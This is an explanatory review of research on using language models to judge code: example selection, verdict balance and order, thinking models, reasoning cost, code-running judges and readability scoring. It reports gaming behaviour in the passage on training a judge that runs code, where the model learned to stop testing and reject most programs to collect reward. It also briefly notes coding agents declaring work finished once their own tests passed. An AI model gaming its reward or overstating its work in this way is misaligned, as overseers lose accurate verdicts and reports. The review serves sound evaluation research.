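With balanced examples and a balanced test set, the gains for the three ordinary models shrink to between 1.3 and 1.9 points. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, although comparing prompts on the same pairs is somewhat more precise. The examples made no difference to o1-mini, a thinking model. They also didn't make reasoning work better, and asking the ordinary models to reason lowered their accuracy with or without examples.

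### Retrieving similar programs

Zhao and colleagues used the same plain example for every program. The alternative is to store judged programs and retrieve those most similar to the one being judged.

Das, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning as an Effective Estimator of Functional Correctness of LLM-Generated Code*, did this for judging correctness. To build their store of examples, they used Codestral 22B to write ten solutions to each of 877 Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, and ran tests to sort the solutions into correct and incorrect ones. The paper's abstract refers to examples of functionally correct code, but the prompt contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, usually four of each.

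To find similar examples, the researchers used CodeBERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related content tend to have similar embeddings. The similarity between the new case and a stored one is

α × (similarity of the problems) + (1 − α) × (similarity of the programs)

With α = 1 only the problems count, with α = 0 only the programs, and with α = 0.5 both count equally. The judge, CodeLlama 7B, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the new program is correct, and its score is

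P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The score is for ranking programs, so Das and colleagues measured how close to the top the correct ones came, using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). They add 1 / log₂(i + 1) for each correct program at rank i, then divide the sum by the largest sum any ordering could achieve. If one of three programs is correct, the nDCG is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when second and 0.5 when third.

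Codestral and CodeLlama generated the test programs as solutions to 164 Python problems from HumanEval and 974 Java problems from a translation of MBPP. The global figures below come from ranking solutions to different problems together, while the local figures come from ranking the ten solutions to each problem separately and averaging the results across problems.

| Solutions and ranking | No examples | Similar problems | Similar programs | Both |
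|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral, Python, global | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.915 |
| Codestral, Java, global | 0.890 | 0.904 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| CodeLlama, Python, global | 0.797 | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.880 |
| CodeLlama, Java, global | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.887 | 0.873 |
| Codestral, Python, local | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Codestral, Java, local | 0.570 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.549 |
| CodeLlama, Python, local | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.312 | 0.318 |
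| CodeLlama, Java, local | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.270 | 0.271 |

The improvement is less consistent in the table than Das and colleagues say. The one large gain is in the global ranking of CodeLlama's Python solutions, from 0.797 to 0.880. Gains in the local ranking, which matters more to a developer choosing among candidates for one task, are at most 0.023. On Codestral's Java solutions, the judge without examples did better than all three versions with them. Chain of thought had a similar effect in Zhuo's experiment, where it made scores more comparable across tasks but hardly improved the ranking within a task.

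The experiment also had no condition with randomly chosen examples, so the gains could come from having any balanced set of examples, whether or not they resemble the new program.

Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, compared random examples with examples retrieved for their similarity to the function being examined. Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that each function was vulnerable and had to name its weakness or weaknesses from a list of four that included buffer overflow. This is a narrower task than deciding whether code is safe. With ten examples, the model named exactly the right set for 48.6% of the functions when the examples were similar and 38.9% when they were random.

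Much of this advantage may come from copying the examples' labels. Trad and Chehab also gave each function the labels of its nearest neighbour in the store, without using a language model. These labels were exactly right for 41.8% of the functions, more often than Gemini's were with ten random examples. Similar code often has the same kind of weakness, so a neighbour's label helps predict it. The label is much less useful for judging correctness, since a correct and a faulty solution to the same task can differ by a single call to `set`.

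A yes-or-no test of vulnerability comes closer to a correctness verdict. Hannan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, compared random examples, the most similar ones, and ones that the judge had previously got wrong. The last method rests on the idea that a judge has most to learn from its own mistakes. *ALLURE*, which the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes, similarly keeps adding cases in which the judge deviated strongly. These are GPT-5-mini's accuracies in percent, with 20 examples in each prompt:

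| Test set | No examples | Random | From mistakes | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, Python | 76.3 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 89.5 |
| NodeMedic, JavaScript | 75.7 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| SVEN, C and C++ | 53.3 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| DiverseVul, C and C++ | 59.3 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 59.0 |
| PrimeVul, C and C++ | 53.5 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 55.5 |

Similar examples clearly beat random ones only on SVEN's Python functions. There are just 76 of these, so the 13-point gain of similar examples over no examples amounts to ten more correct verdicts in a single run. The Python set also covers only four kinds of weakness, so a similar example is likely to have the same fault. But SVEN's C and C++ set covers only seven kinds, and random examples did better than similar ones there.

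The examples from mistakes had a more drastic effect on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. With them, it labeled every program vulnerable on four of the five test sets. On SVEN's Python functions, its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 50%, but its F1 for the vulnerable class rose from 0.59 to 0.67, so the F1 score alone would make this look like an improvement.

Neighbouring fields give similar advice about choosing examples, though their evidence applies only loosely to judging code. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (2026), on writing tests, found that retrieving examples by problem and code together was the most promising method, though the baseline did nearly as well. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), on judging whether documents are relevant to a search, cites a comparison of seven selection strategies that recommended using many examples from the same query.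 For a code judge, the equivalent would be other solutions to the same task with known verdicts, which a new task usually lacks.

### The mix of verdicts and their order

CodeLlama's collapse on CodeJudge-Eval suggests that the verdicts in the examples can matter more than the programs. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this directly, though not on code. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether short answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The answers stayed the same and only the four examples changed. On 200 answers from each of two datasets, the judge accepted the following shares:

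| Examples with the verdict "accept" | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of four (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three of four | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three accepted examples in the prompt, the judge made 66 false acceptances and 7 false rejections on the first dataset. With one accepted example, it made 33 false acceptances and 30 false rejections. The judge's agreement with people on individual answers was no better with three accepted examples than with the balanced sets, so the extra acceptances did not reflect better judgment.

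Including more rejected than accepted examples had no comparable effect. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the judge already tended to accept, so accepted examples reinforced that tendency while rejected ones had to overcome it. If that is right, a code judge that tends to reject could show the reverse, with rejected examples doing more harm. The evidence for the asymmetry is thin, because only one set had three accepted examples, and that set also had a different mix of question types.

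The same experiments show that a single choice of examples can be misleading. With one example in the prompt, the judge's acceptance rate on the first dataset ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% over five random draws. The model that wrote the answers also saw the example, so some of this variation may come from the answers rather than the judge. The first draw alone would have suggested a gain of 16 points over no example, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. CodeJudge-Eval used the same example for all its one-example results, so a different example program might have given quite different figures.

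For graded scores, the examples have to cover the scale. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama models scored interview answers using examples from the low, middle and high end of the human ratings. Using only high-scoring examples made the models overestimate scores more, while using only low-scoring ones left them unable to recognise the better answers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) automatically selects varied examples for judging stories by clustering the human scores and picking representative examples.

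The order of the examples can also affect the verdict. In the interview experiment, when the prompt had four or more examples, the scores moved towards the last example's score. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the same examples changed performance from state-of-the-art to the level of guessing. In that work, adding more examples raised performance but did little to reduce the variation.

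To separate the effects of example order and example choice, one has to vary them separately. *Order Matters* (2025) first shuffles a fixed set of examples and measures how much the accuracy varies. It then swaps in other examples but orders them by a fixed rule, so that changing the examples doesn't also change how they are ordered. For classification, the rule groups examples by label and sorts them alphabetically.

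### From a handful to hundreds

The best number of examples differs widely between experiments. GPT-4o did best with one example on CodeJudge-Eval's easy setting, while the interview judges did best with three. Das and colleagues settled on three or four correct programs and the same number of incorrect ones. In Trad and Chehab's experiment, results kept improving as the number of retrieved examples grew, and F1 rose from 36% with no examples to 74% with 20.

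Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used far more examples, up to 512, in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* GPT-4o rated another model's answers to school mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed when it judged the same answers again. Adding examples that included a rating and a written reason made it more consistent, but the improvement levelled off at about 128 examples.

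More consistent evaluations are not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4o wrote the ratings and reasons in the examples itself, so the examples may simply have reinforced its existing tendencies. Song and colleagues also report that the quality of the evaluations improved, but they again used GPT-4o to judge that quality.

A comparison prompt added many questions and answers without evaluations, followed by only four evaluated ones. The unevaluated examples hardly improved consistency. Because they lacked both a rating and a reason, the comparison can't show which of the two makes an example useful. In the evaluated examples, the reason came after the rating, so the comparison did not test chain-of-thought examples.

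Hundreds of examples would make every prompt to a code judge expensive. Asking the judge for several scores may be a cheaper way to steady the results. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested this on GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. Their benchmark has no code category. It has the judge score four answers, and the best one should get the highest score.

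| Prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a poor answer and its score as an example | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| With a one-sentence criterion for the type of task | 74.7% | 83.6% |

Accuracy was 72.4% whether the example was a good answer or came from an unrelated category. This suggests that the example mainly helped the model use the scale more consistently. Averaging eight scores did this better. With averaging, adding the example barely improved accuracy, whereas adding the one-sentence criterion still raised it by two points.

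## Do models that reason by default still need these prompts?

A thinking model gains little from a general instruction to reason step by step, because it already does so. Worked examples can make it less accurate. More specific prompts can still help. A template that specified what evidence to collect made two strong models from late 2025 clearly better at judging code, and running the code can raise accuracy further.

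### Thinking models on CodeJudgeBench

CodeJudgeBench (Jiang et al., 2025) tests 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer. The pairs come from 1,055 competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025.

| Task | Pairs | What the judge sees besides the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 2,103 | Two programs |
| Code repair | 2,409 | A faulty program, its error message and two attempted repairs |
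| Test generation | 840 | Two test cases, each an input with its supposed output |

Strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers, so the faults are often subtle. General-purpose judges were prompted to write their own solution, then compare both answers with it and pick one, with no ties. Models trained as judges used their developers' published prompts. Every judge evaluated each pair in both orders. Its accuracy is the average over the two orders, and guessing would give 50%.

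| Judge | Type | Generation | Repair | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking | 81.98 | 84.93 | 79.46 | 82.12 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Thinking | 79.15 | 83.33 | 77.32 | 79.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking | 74.89 | 75.05 | 67.32 | 72.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | 71.23 | 71.52 | 54.05 | 65.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 58.32 | 65.90 | 53.15 | 59.12 |
| Prometheus-14B | Ordinary, trained as a judge | 59.08 | 62.76 | 49.29 | 57.04 |
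| Self-Taught-70B | Ordinary, trained as a judge | 57.42 | 59.92 | 51.73 | 56.36 |

The three ordinary models in the table also had to write out their reasoning before choosing. They still did worse on average than Qwen3-8B, although one of them, Self-Taught-70B, is almost nine times its size. Qwen3-8B's lead comes from generation and repair, and on test cases it was barely better than guessing.

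An ordinary model that follows a chain-of-thought prompt usually goes through the program once and then gives its verdict. A thinking model's training encourages it to try further inputs, go back when something doesn't fit, and check its own steps. On the function `sorted(nums)[-2]`, which should return the second-largest distinct number, its reasoning might run:

```
For [1, 2, 3] the function returns 2, which is right.
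But the task says "distinct". What if the largest number repeats?
For [5, 5, 3] the sorted list is [3, 5, 5], so it returns 5.
Does sorting remove duplicates? No, so 5 really is the result.
The answer should be 3. The program is wrong.
```

An ordinary model could stop after the first line and accept the program. Jiang and colleagues attribute the thinking models' lead largely to this self-checking, but they did not test its effect separately. Evidence from code writing is weaker. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) found that writing unit tests was the reasoning action most strongly linked to a correct program, but the link was weak.

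Most of the thinking models in the benchmark are also newer than the others, so the closest to a fair comparison is between two models built on the 32B version of Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Coder, trained further on code, averaged 57.20%, while R1-Distill, trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 67.70%. RM-R1-32B, which is R1-Distill with further training as a judge, scored lower than R1-Distill, averaging 62.60%.

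Jiang and colleagues labeled a benchmark pair hard when few of the top judges got it right, so low scores on hard pairs partly reflect that definition. R1-Distill-32B was right on 95% of the easy generation pairs and 37% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The difficulty levels can't show that difficult algorithms or long programs caused the errors.

### Ties, order and the text around the code

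Jiang and colleagues also had ten thinking models score each program alone from 1 to 5, and counted the program with the higher score as the judge's choice. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 60.4% of comparisons were ties. Qwen3-14B scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7.6%, and tied on the rest. Excluding ties, it chose the correct program 86% of the time.

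Breaking each tie with a coin toss would give Qwen3-14B an accuracy of 68.9% when it scored the programs separately, compared with 72.4% when it saw both together. Qwen3-32B would get 64.1%, compared with 74.9%. So direct comparison seems to help these judges find the fault, as well as forcing them to choose. The benchmark did not include G-Eval's averaged scores, which would break many of the ties.

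In pairwise judging, swapping the order of the two programs changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Qwen3-32B did better on generation when the correct program came first, but on repair when it came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports that stronger judges have less position bias but still have some.

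Position bias does more damage when a judge has to pick the best of several programs. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five candidates per problem, counting a success only if the judge preferred the correct program to every wrong one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on single generation pairs, at 72.9% and 72.4%, but their success rates with five candidates written by Gemini 2.5 Pro were 29.9% and 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap to AceReason's stronger position bias.

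The judges were also slightly more accurate when they were given the coding model's full response. Averaged over twelve judges, accuracy was 71.4% with the full response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed. Nearly all the benefit of the text around the code came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, where it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 65.4%. The text made practically no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote only code. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, it did best without the surrounding text. In the version of the study published in 2026, Jiang and colleagues report that misleading comments and changed variable names made all the judges unstable.

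### One model with thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without thinking, which allows a much cleaner comparison. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on the pairs from RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. They switched thinking on without changing the prompt. With thinking off, they also tried adding solved examples, a rubric, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

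These results are for RewardBench's reasoning category, in which about two thirds of the pairs are code and the rest are mathematics. Compute is relative to the plain prompt without thinking.

| Method | 1.7B, accuracy | 1.7B, compute | 4B, accuracy | 4B, compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 65.79% | 1.00 | 77.06% | 1.00 |
| Seven examples | 66.09% | 8.72 | 79.15% | 8.74 |
| Rubric | 63.41% | 1.26 | 78.52% | 1.26 |
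| Reference answer | 74.41% | 1.56 | 85.65% | 1.55 |
| Thinking | 86.92% | 2.89 | 96.08% | 2.45 |

Thinking added 19 to 21 points. Including seven examples in the prompt added at most two points and took at least three times as much compute as thinking, because the judge has to process all the example answers for every new pair. The reference answer was the best of the prompt additions, although the compute figures seem to leave out the compute used to write it. Thinking also raised the share of the 4B model's verdicts in this category that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, from 76.4% to 96.4%.

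On safety questions, however, the 4B model did better with a rubric (95.3%) than with thinking (87.7%). Jayarao and colleagues suggest that this is because judging safety means applying a specific policy, which the rubric spells out. A rubric could help in the same way with a team's own coding conventions, which a model can't work out by thinking longer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made the same comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8B parameters on three benchmarks. Thinking helped most with mathematics and code. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases by leading the judge to consider irrelevant points. Thinking also made less difference for larger models, which were already more accurate without it. Switching on thinking in a frontier model is therefore unlikely to bring a 20-point gain.

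### Adding instructions and examples to a thinking judge

Jayarao and colleagues tested few-shot examples only with thinking turned off, so their results don't show whether a thinking judge would benefit from them. When Li and colleagues tested program equivalence, neither examples nor a request for reasoning made a real difference to the thinking model o1-mini.

Two studies of general reasoning, neither of which tested models as judges, are more discouraging. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples taken from a dataset made thinking models significantly worse, while simply asking for step-by-step reasoning helped marginally. The proposed explanation is that the examples distract a model that can already reason, because it must also adapt to their style and format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked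 examples no longer improved strong recent models on mathematics, and mainly showed them the expected answer format.

Examples can still give a judge information it couldn't work out by reasoning, such as how strict to be. In Hannan and colleagues' experiment on vulnerable code, the judge was GPT-5-mini, which reasons by default, and random examples still made it somewhat more accurate on most of the test sets.

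Longer prompts can also make a thinking judge's cut-off stricter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested a range of models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on judging whether answers were accurate, though not on code. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 96.6% with the base prompt to 96.0% with a long in-context version. But the long version cut the number of overly lenient verdicts from about 330 to 249 and roughly tripled the number of overly strict ones, from 76 to 226.

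The best evidence that a prompt can still improve a strong judge comes from *Agentic Code Reasoning*. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had to decide whether two patches to a project would pass and fail the same tests. They could search the project's files but not run its code. With the ordinary prompt they reasoned however they liked. The other prompt gave them a template to fill in, which in shortened form looks like this:

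```
What each patch changes: ...
What the tests check: ...
For each test:
  Result with patch 1, traced through the code: ...
  Result with patch 2, traced through the code: ...
  Same or different: ...
If any result differs, the code that causes it: ...
Conclusion: EQUIVALENT or NOT EQUIVALENT
```

One pair of patches was meant to fix how the web framework Django prints two-digit years. The first called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. When the judge reasoned freely, it treated this as Python's built-in `format` and declared the patches equivalent. When it had to trace the call, it found that the same file defines its own `format` function, which takes a date. That function raises an error when given a number, so the first patch fails.

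| Judge and test set | Free reasoning | Template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 170 difficult pairs | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10 and 28 |
| Opus 4.5, 200 patches compared with the known fix | 87.0% | 93.0% | 20 and 38 |
| Sonnet 4.5, the same 200 patches | 84.5% | 91.5% | 21 and 43 |

On the difficult pairs, the template reduced wrong verdicts from 37 to 19. Most of the improvement was on equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On pairs that differed, it rose from 78.6% to 82.9%. The template therefore mainly stopped the judge from seeing differences that didn't matter. In Jin and Chen's experiments, by contrast, asking judges to explain or fix the code made them reject more correct code.

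Some of the gain may come from extra work, since the judge took about two to three times as many steps with the template and was not tested reasoning freely for equally long. But access to the files alone made little difference. On the 200 patches, Opus 4.5 was right 86.0% of the time when it saw only the problem and the patches, and 87.0% when it could explore the project without a template. Even with the template, some of its mistakes came from assuming what a function did instead of following the code to the end.

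### How well current models judge

Current models judge short programs well. The six models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* would be right about 94% of the time on an even mix of correct and faulty programs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 with thinking scored 93.4% on JudgeBench, a general set of answer pairs that includes some code.

Changes to real projects are much harder to judge. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, review code that the same ten models had written as coding agents. Each reviewer saw 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. Half were correct according to hidden tests, and each wrong implementation was matched with a correct one by the same model for the same request.

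The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, both GLM models and Kimi K3 were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta summarise discernment with Youden's J:

J = H − F

H and F are again the shares of wrong and correct programs that the judge rejects. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment, and no judge scored above 0.15. The lenient and strict models made opposite mistakes, but none could reliably tell correct programs from wrong ones.

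One reason for the poor result is that the wrong implementations were hard to spot. Each came from an agent that had submitted its work as finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so the obvious faults were probably gone. A reviewer that checks the same things as the author will miss the same mistakes. Faulty programs drawn at random would be easier to spot, but in practice a reviewer gets code that an agent has submitted as finished.

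### The cost of longer reasoning

Users pay for a thinking model's reasoning, which can be far longer than the program it concerns. In a code-writing example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a model generated 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a 12-line program of 103 tokens.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) measured how accuracy grows with reasoning length. A 4B model made 231 general decisions, none of them about code, under different limits on its thinking.

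| Limit on thinking | Tokens used on average | Accuracy | Accuracy on hard items | Cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0 | 81.4% | 64.9% | $30 |
| 512 tokens | 462 | 84.8% | 68.5% | $137 |
| 1,024 tokens | 711 | 89.2% | 78.4% | $194 |
| 2,048 tokens | 1,115 | 91.8% | 83.8% | $287 |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,822 | 94.8% | 90.1% | $450 |

The highest thinking limit cost 15 times as much as no thinking and removed nearly three quarters of the errors. It still cost less than GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, which reached 94.4% with an answer of about seven tokens, at $2,477 per million decisions.

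Extra reasoning effort adds little when the judgment is easy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, lowering the judges' reasoning effort from the default reduced their overall accuracy only from 96.5% to 96.4%.

One way to save money is therefore to have the judge think only when thinking is likely to help. Across three sets of answer pairs, thinking made Qwen3-4B use between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to decide from the question and both answers whether the judge should think. On data like its training data, this matched and often exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always thought, at about half the cost. The savings would probably be smaller for a judge that judges only code, since thinking helps most often on code.

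Another option is to have a strong model write one reference solution per task and give it to a smaller judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that a 4B judge with references written by GPT-5.6 reached 88.0% on JudgeBench. This cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgments, almost all of it for the references, compared with $6.76 for GPT-5.6 with thinking as the judge. The cost difference grows when many answers share one reference, as when a developer chooses among dozens of programs for the same task.

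Elaborate prompts can use more tokens than thinking does. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) compared ways of getting Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model that does not reason by default, to check programs. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth was 0.24 with a plain prompt and 0.21 with simple chain of thought. HoarePrompt, a method that has the model reason in words about the program's state as it runs, raised the correlation to 0.31 but used 68 million tokens instead of 0.6 million.

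### Judges that run the program

A judge that can run code no longer has to work out in text what a program returns. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes one such judge, which is prompted to think of unit tests and to write and run code that checks the answer. In a final prompt, the model gets both answers with the output of these checks and has to choose the better one. For the second-largest function, a few lines of code could generate a thousand short lists and compare `sorted(nums)[-2]` with a slower but safer solution. Some of those lists would contain repeated numbers, even if the judge had never thought of that case.

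Even a strong model can miss many faults when it judges by reading alone. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged formal specifications that it had written from descriptions of competition problems. A formal specification states in a precise language what a program must do. The model wrongly rejected 26 of 336 correct specifications and accepted 49 of 191 wrong ones. A concrete test case exposed the error in each of those 49.

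In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge gains from running code. Their benchmark, USACO-Judge, has 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. The judge gets the problem and one program. With tools, it can also write and run its own tests, but it never sees the official ones. Two thirds of the programs are wrong, so a judge that rejects every program is 66.7% accurate.

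| Judge | Can run code | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | No | 66.42% | 64.55% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Yes | 85.56% | 65.34% |
| Arbiter (Qwen3.6-35B after training) | Yes | 94.20% | 84.50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 74.94% | 68.68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 96.30% | 77.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 94.81% | 82.38% |

Running code raised accuracy on easy problems by about 20 points for both models tested this way. On hard problems, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 9 points and Qwen's by less than one, which left Qwen slightly less accurate than a judge that rejects every program. To expose a fault in a program for a hard problem, a judge has to find the rare input that breaks it. Qwen did this for 46% of the faulty programs on hard problems, and for 79% after Deng and colleagues trained it to do so. Claude Opus 4.8 did it for 88% without running any code.

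A judge can easily learn to skip the checking during training. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, a model rewarded only for correct verdicts could do well by rejecting most of them. In a trial run, the model's tool use fell from almost five times per program to less than once, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed below 60%. Deng and colleagues then gave only 0.05 out of 1 for a correct rejection by itself and 0.75 for an input that broke the program. The resulting judge, Arbiter, is useful for choosing among candidate programs. When Qwen3-30B wrote 64 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, a random choice was correct 66.2% of the time, Arbiter's choice was correct 82.6%, and a perfect choice would have been correct 86.3%.

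Tests that the judge writes itself can also mislead it. On a separate set of only faulty programs, Qwen3.6-35B rejected about 87% when it could only read them, but 67% to 72% when it could run them. It probably assumed that programs that passed its tests were correct. Cuadron and Gupta found the same weakness in coding agents, which declared their work finished once their own tests passed, even though passing barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

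## Do the methods help with readability and student marks?

People, rather than tests, decide how readable a program is or how many marks a student deserves, so a judge can only try to match human opinion. In the largest comparison of prompts for readability, neither asking for reasoning nor giving scored examples brought judges closer to the human ratings. When models mark student programs, asking for reasoning has helped some of them, and several of the largest gains came when the model also had a rubric.

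### Four prompts for readability

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of prompt on a benchmark called CoReEval. The benchmark has 656 pieces of code in Java, Python and CUDA (a language for programming graphics processors), all from three older datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. About 120 computer science students rated the first dataset, which contains very short Java snippets. More than 5,000 developers rated the second, which comes from open-source projects in all three languages. Nine students rated the third, which contains 200 Java methods and appears to include the 124 pieces of code whose ratings had an alpha of only 0.23.

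The ten judges were four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and six models with between 4 and 7 billion parameters. The zero-shot prompt listed criteria such as naming, indentation and comments, and asked for a score from 0 to 20 with a short justification. The few-shot prompt added scored snippets, and the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to go through the criteria one by one before scoring. The fourth prompt, tree-of-thought, asked the model to play three experts who each assess the code and then agree on a score.

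The researchers converted all scores to the 1-to-5 scale that the humans used. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score.

| Prompt | Average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.57 | 0.89 |
| Chain of thought | 3.70 | 0.93 |
| Tree of thought | 3.92 | 1.04 |
| Few-shot | 3.86 | 1.08 |

The plain prompt came closest to the human ratings, but it beat chain of thought by only 0.04 points. The prompts with larger errors also gave higher scores, and the judges' scores were already too high. The judges rated 65% of the code readable, while people rated 44% readable.

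The whole ranking of the prompts could therefore arise because some produce higher scores than others. If a prompt raises every score by 0.29 points, the average error can grow by up to 0.29. The few-shot scores were on average 0.29 points above the zero-shot ones, and their average error was 0.19 larger, which is within that limit. The same holds for the other two prompts. A uniform shift would not change how the judge ranks programs. The examples may have pushed scores up, since one sample evaluation in the few-shot prompts has a score of 17 out of 20.

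Ouédraogo and colleagues report the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings only by language, not by prompt, so it doesn't show whether a prompt changed the ranking. The correlation was 0.25 for Java and practically zero for Python and CUDA. A readability model that Scalabrino and colleagues built in 2018 from measured properties of the code did slightly better on Java, with a Pearson correlation of 0.31. The judges' figures combine all ten models, so an individual model could have done considerably better.

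The choice of model probably mattered at least as much as the prompt. Errors ranged from 0.56 for Mistral Large to 0.86 for a 7B DeepSeek model. These are all below the lowest error in the table above, so the researchers must have calculated the two sets of figures differently, and the figures can't be compared directly.

### Criteria that developers care about

Ouédraogo and colleagues also replaced the general criteria with six that earlier studies had drawn from developers. For ordinary code, these included nesting depth, whether the code's goal is clear, and whether it reads naturally from top to bottom. For test code, they included descriptive test names and readable assertions (the lines that state what a test expects).

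These criteria changed the justifications far more than the scores. The share of justifications that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85% for ordinary Java code, and the share that mentioned assertions rose from 15% to 94% for Java tests. But the average error over all the code barely changed, from 0.983 with the general criteria to 0.996 with the new ones. It fell from 0.882 to 0.835 on Java tests and rose from 0.967 to 1.012 on ordinary Java code. The spread between different models' scores for the same snippet grew by about two thirds.

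One likely reason is that the human raters never used these criteria. The ratings were made between 2009 and 2018, and the criteria come from studies published in 2024. A judge prompted to penalise deep nesting will agree less with raters who didn't mind it. The prompt that combined the new criteria with chain of thought also required the model to reply only in a fixed format that began with the score, which left no room to reason first.

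In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale and colleagues (2025) used few-shot prompting to predict how individual developers would rate the readability of code. Few-shot prompting did worse than a model based on measured features, even though that model was not tailored to individual developers. Up to a third of the developers' ratings were inconsistent, which limits how well any method could do.

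### Current models against a formula

The judges in CoReEval are now several generations old. In October 2026, Wang and Barr tested GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,100 pieces of code from six datasets, including the three that CoReEval uses (*Back to the Future*, 2026). They used a zero-shot prompt because CoReEval had found it best. It had the lowest average error in CoReEval, but Wang and Barr measured rank correlation, and CoReEval does not compare prompts on that measure. They did not test chain of thought or examples, which might have done better on rank correlation.

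They compared the two judges with their own formula, which adds up 11 weighted features of the code. Some are simple, such as the length of the longest line and the number of operators per line. Others are measured with small language models. For example, one feature is how hard it is for such a model to predict the start of each name from the code before it, since a misleading name is harder to predict than one that fits.

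The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings. It also includes a 2011 formula by Posnett and colleagues that uses only three measures of a program. For each dataset, Wang and Barr fitted the weights of their own formula on the other five.

| Dataset and size | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Posnett's formula | Wang and Barr's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBJP, 17 | 0.759 | 0.740 | 0.500 | 0.869 |
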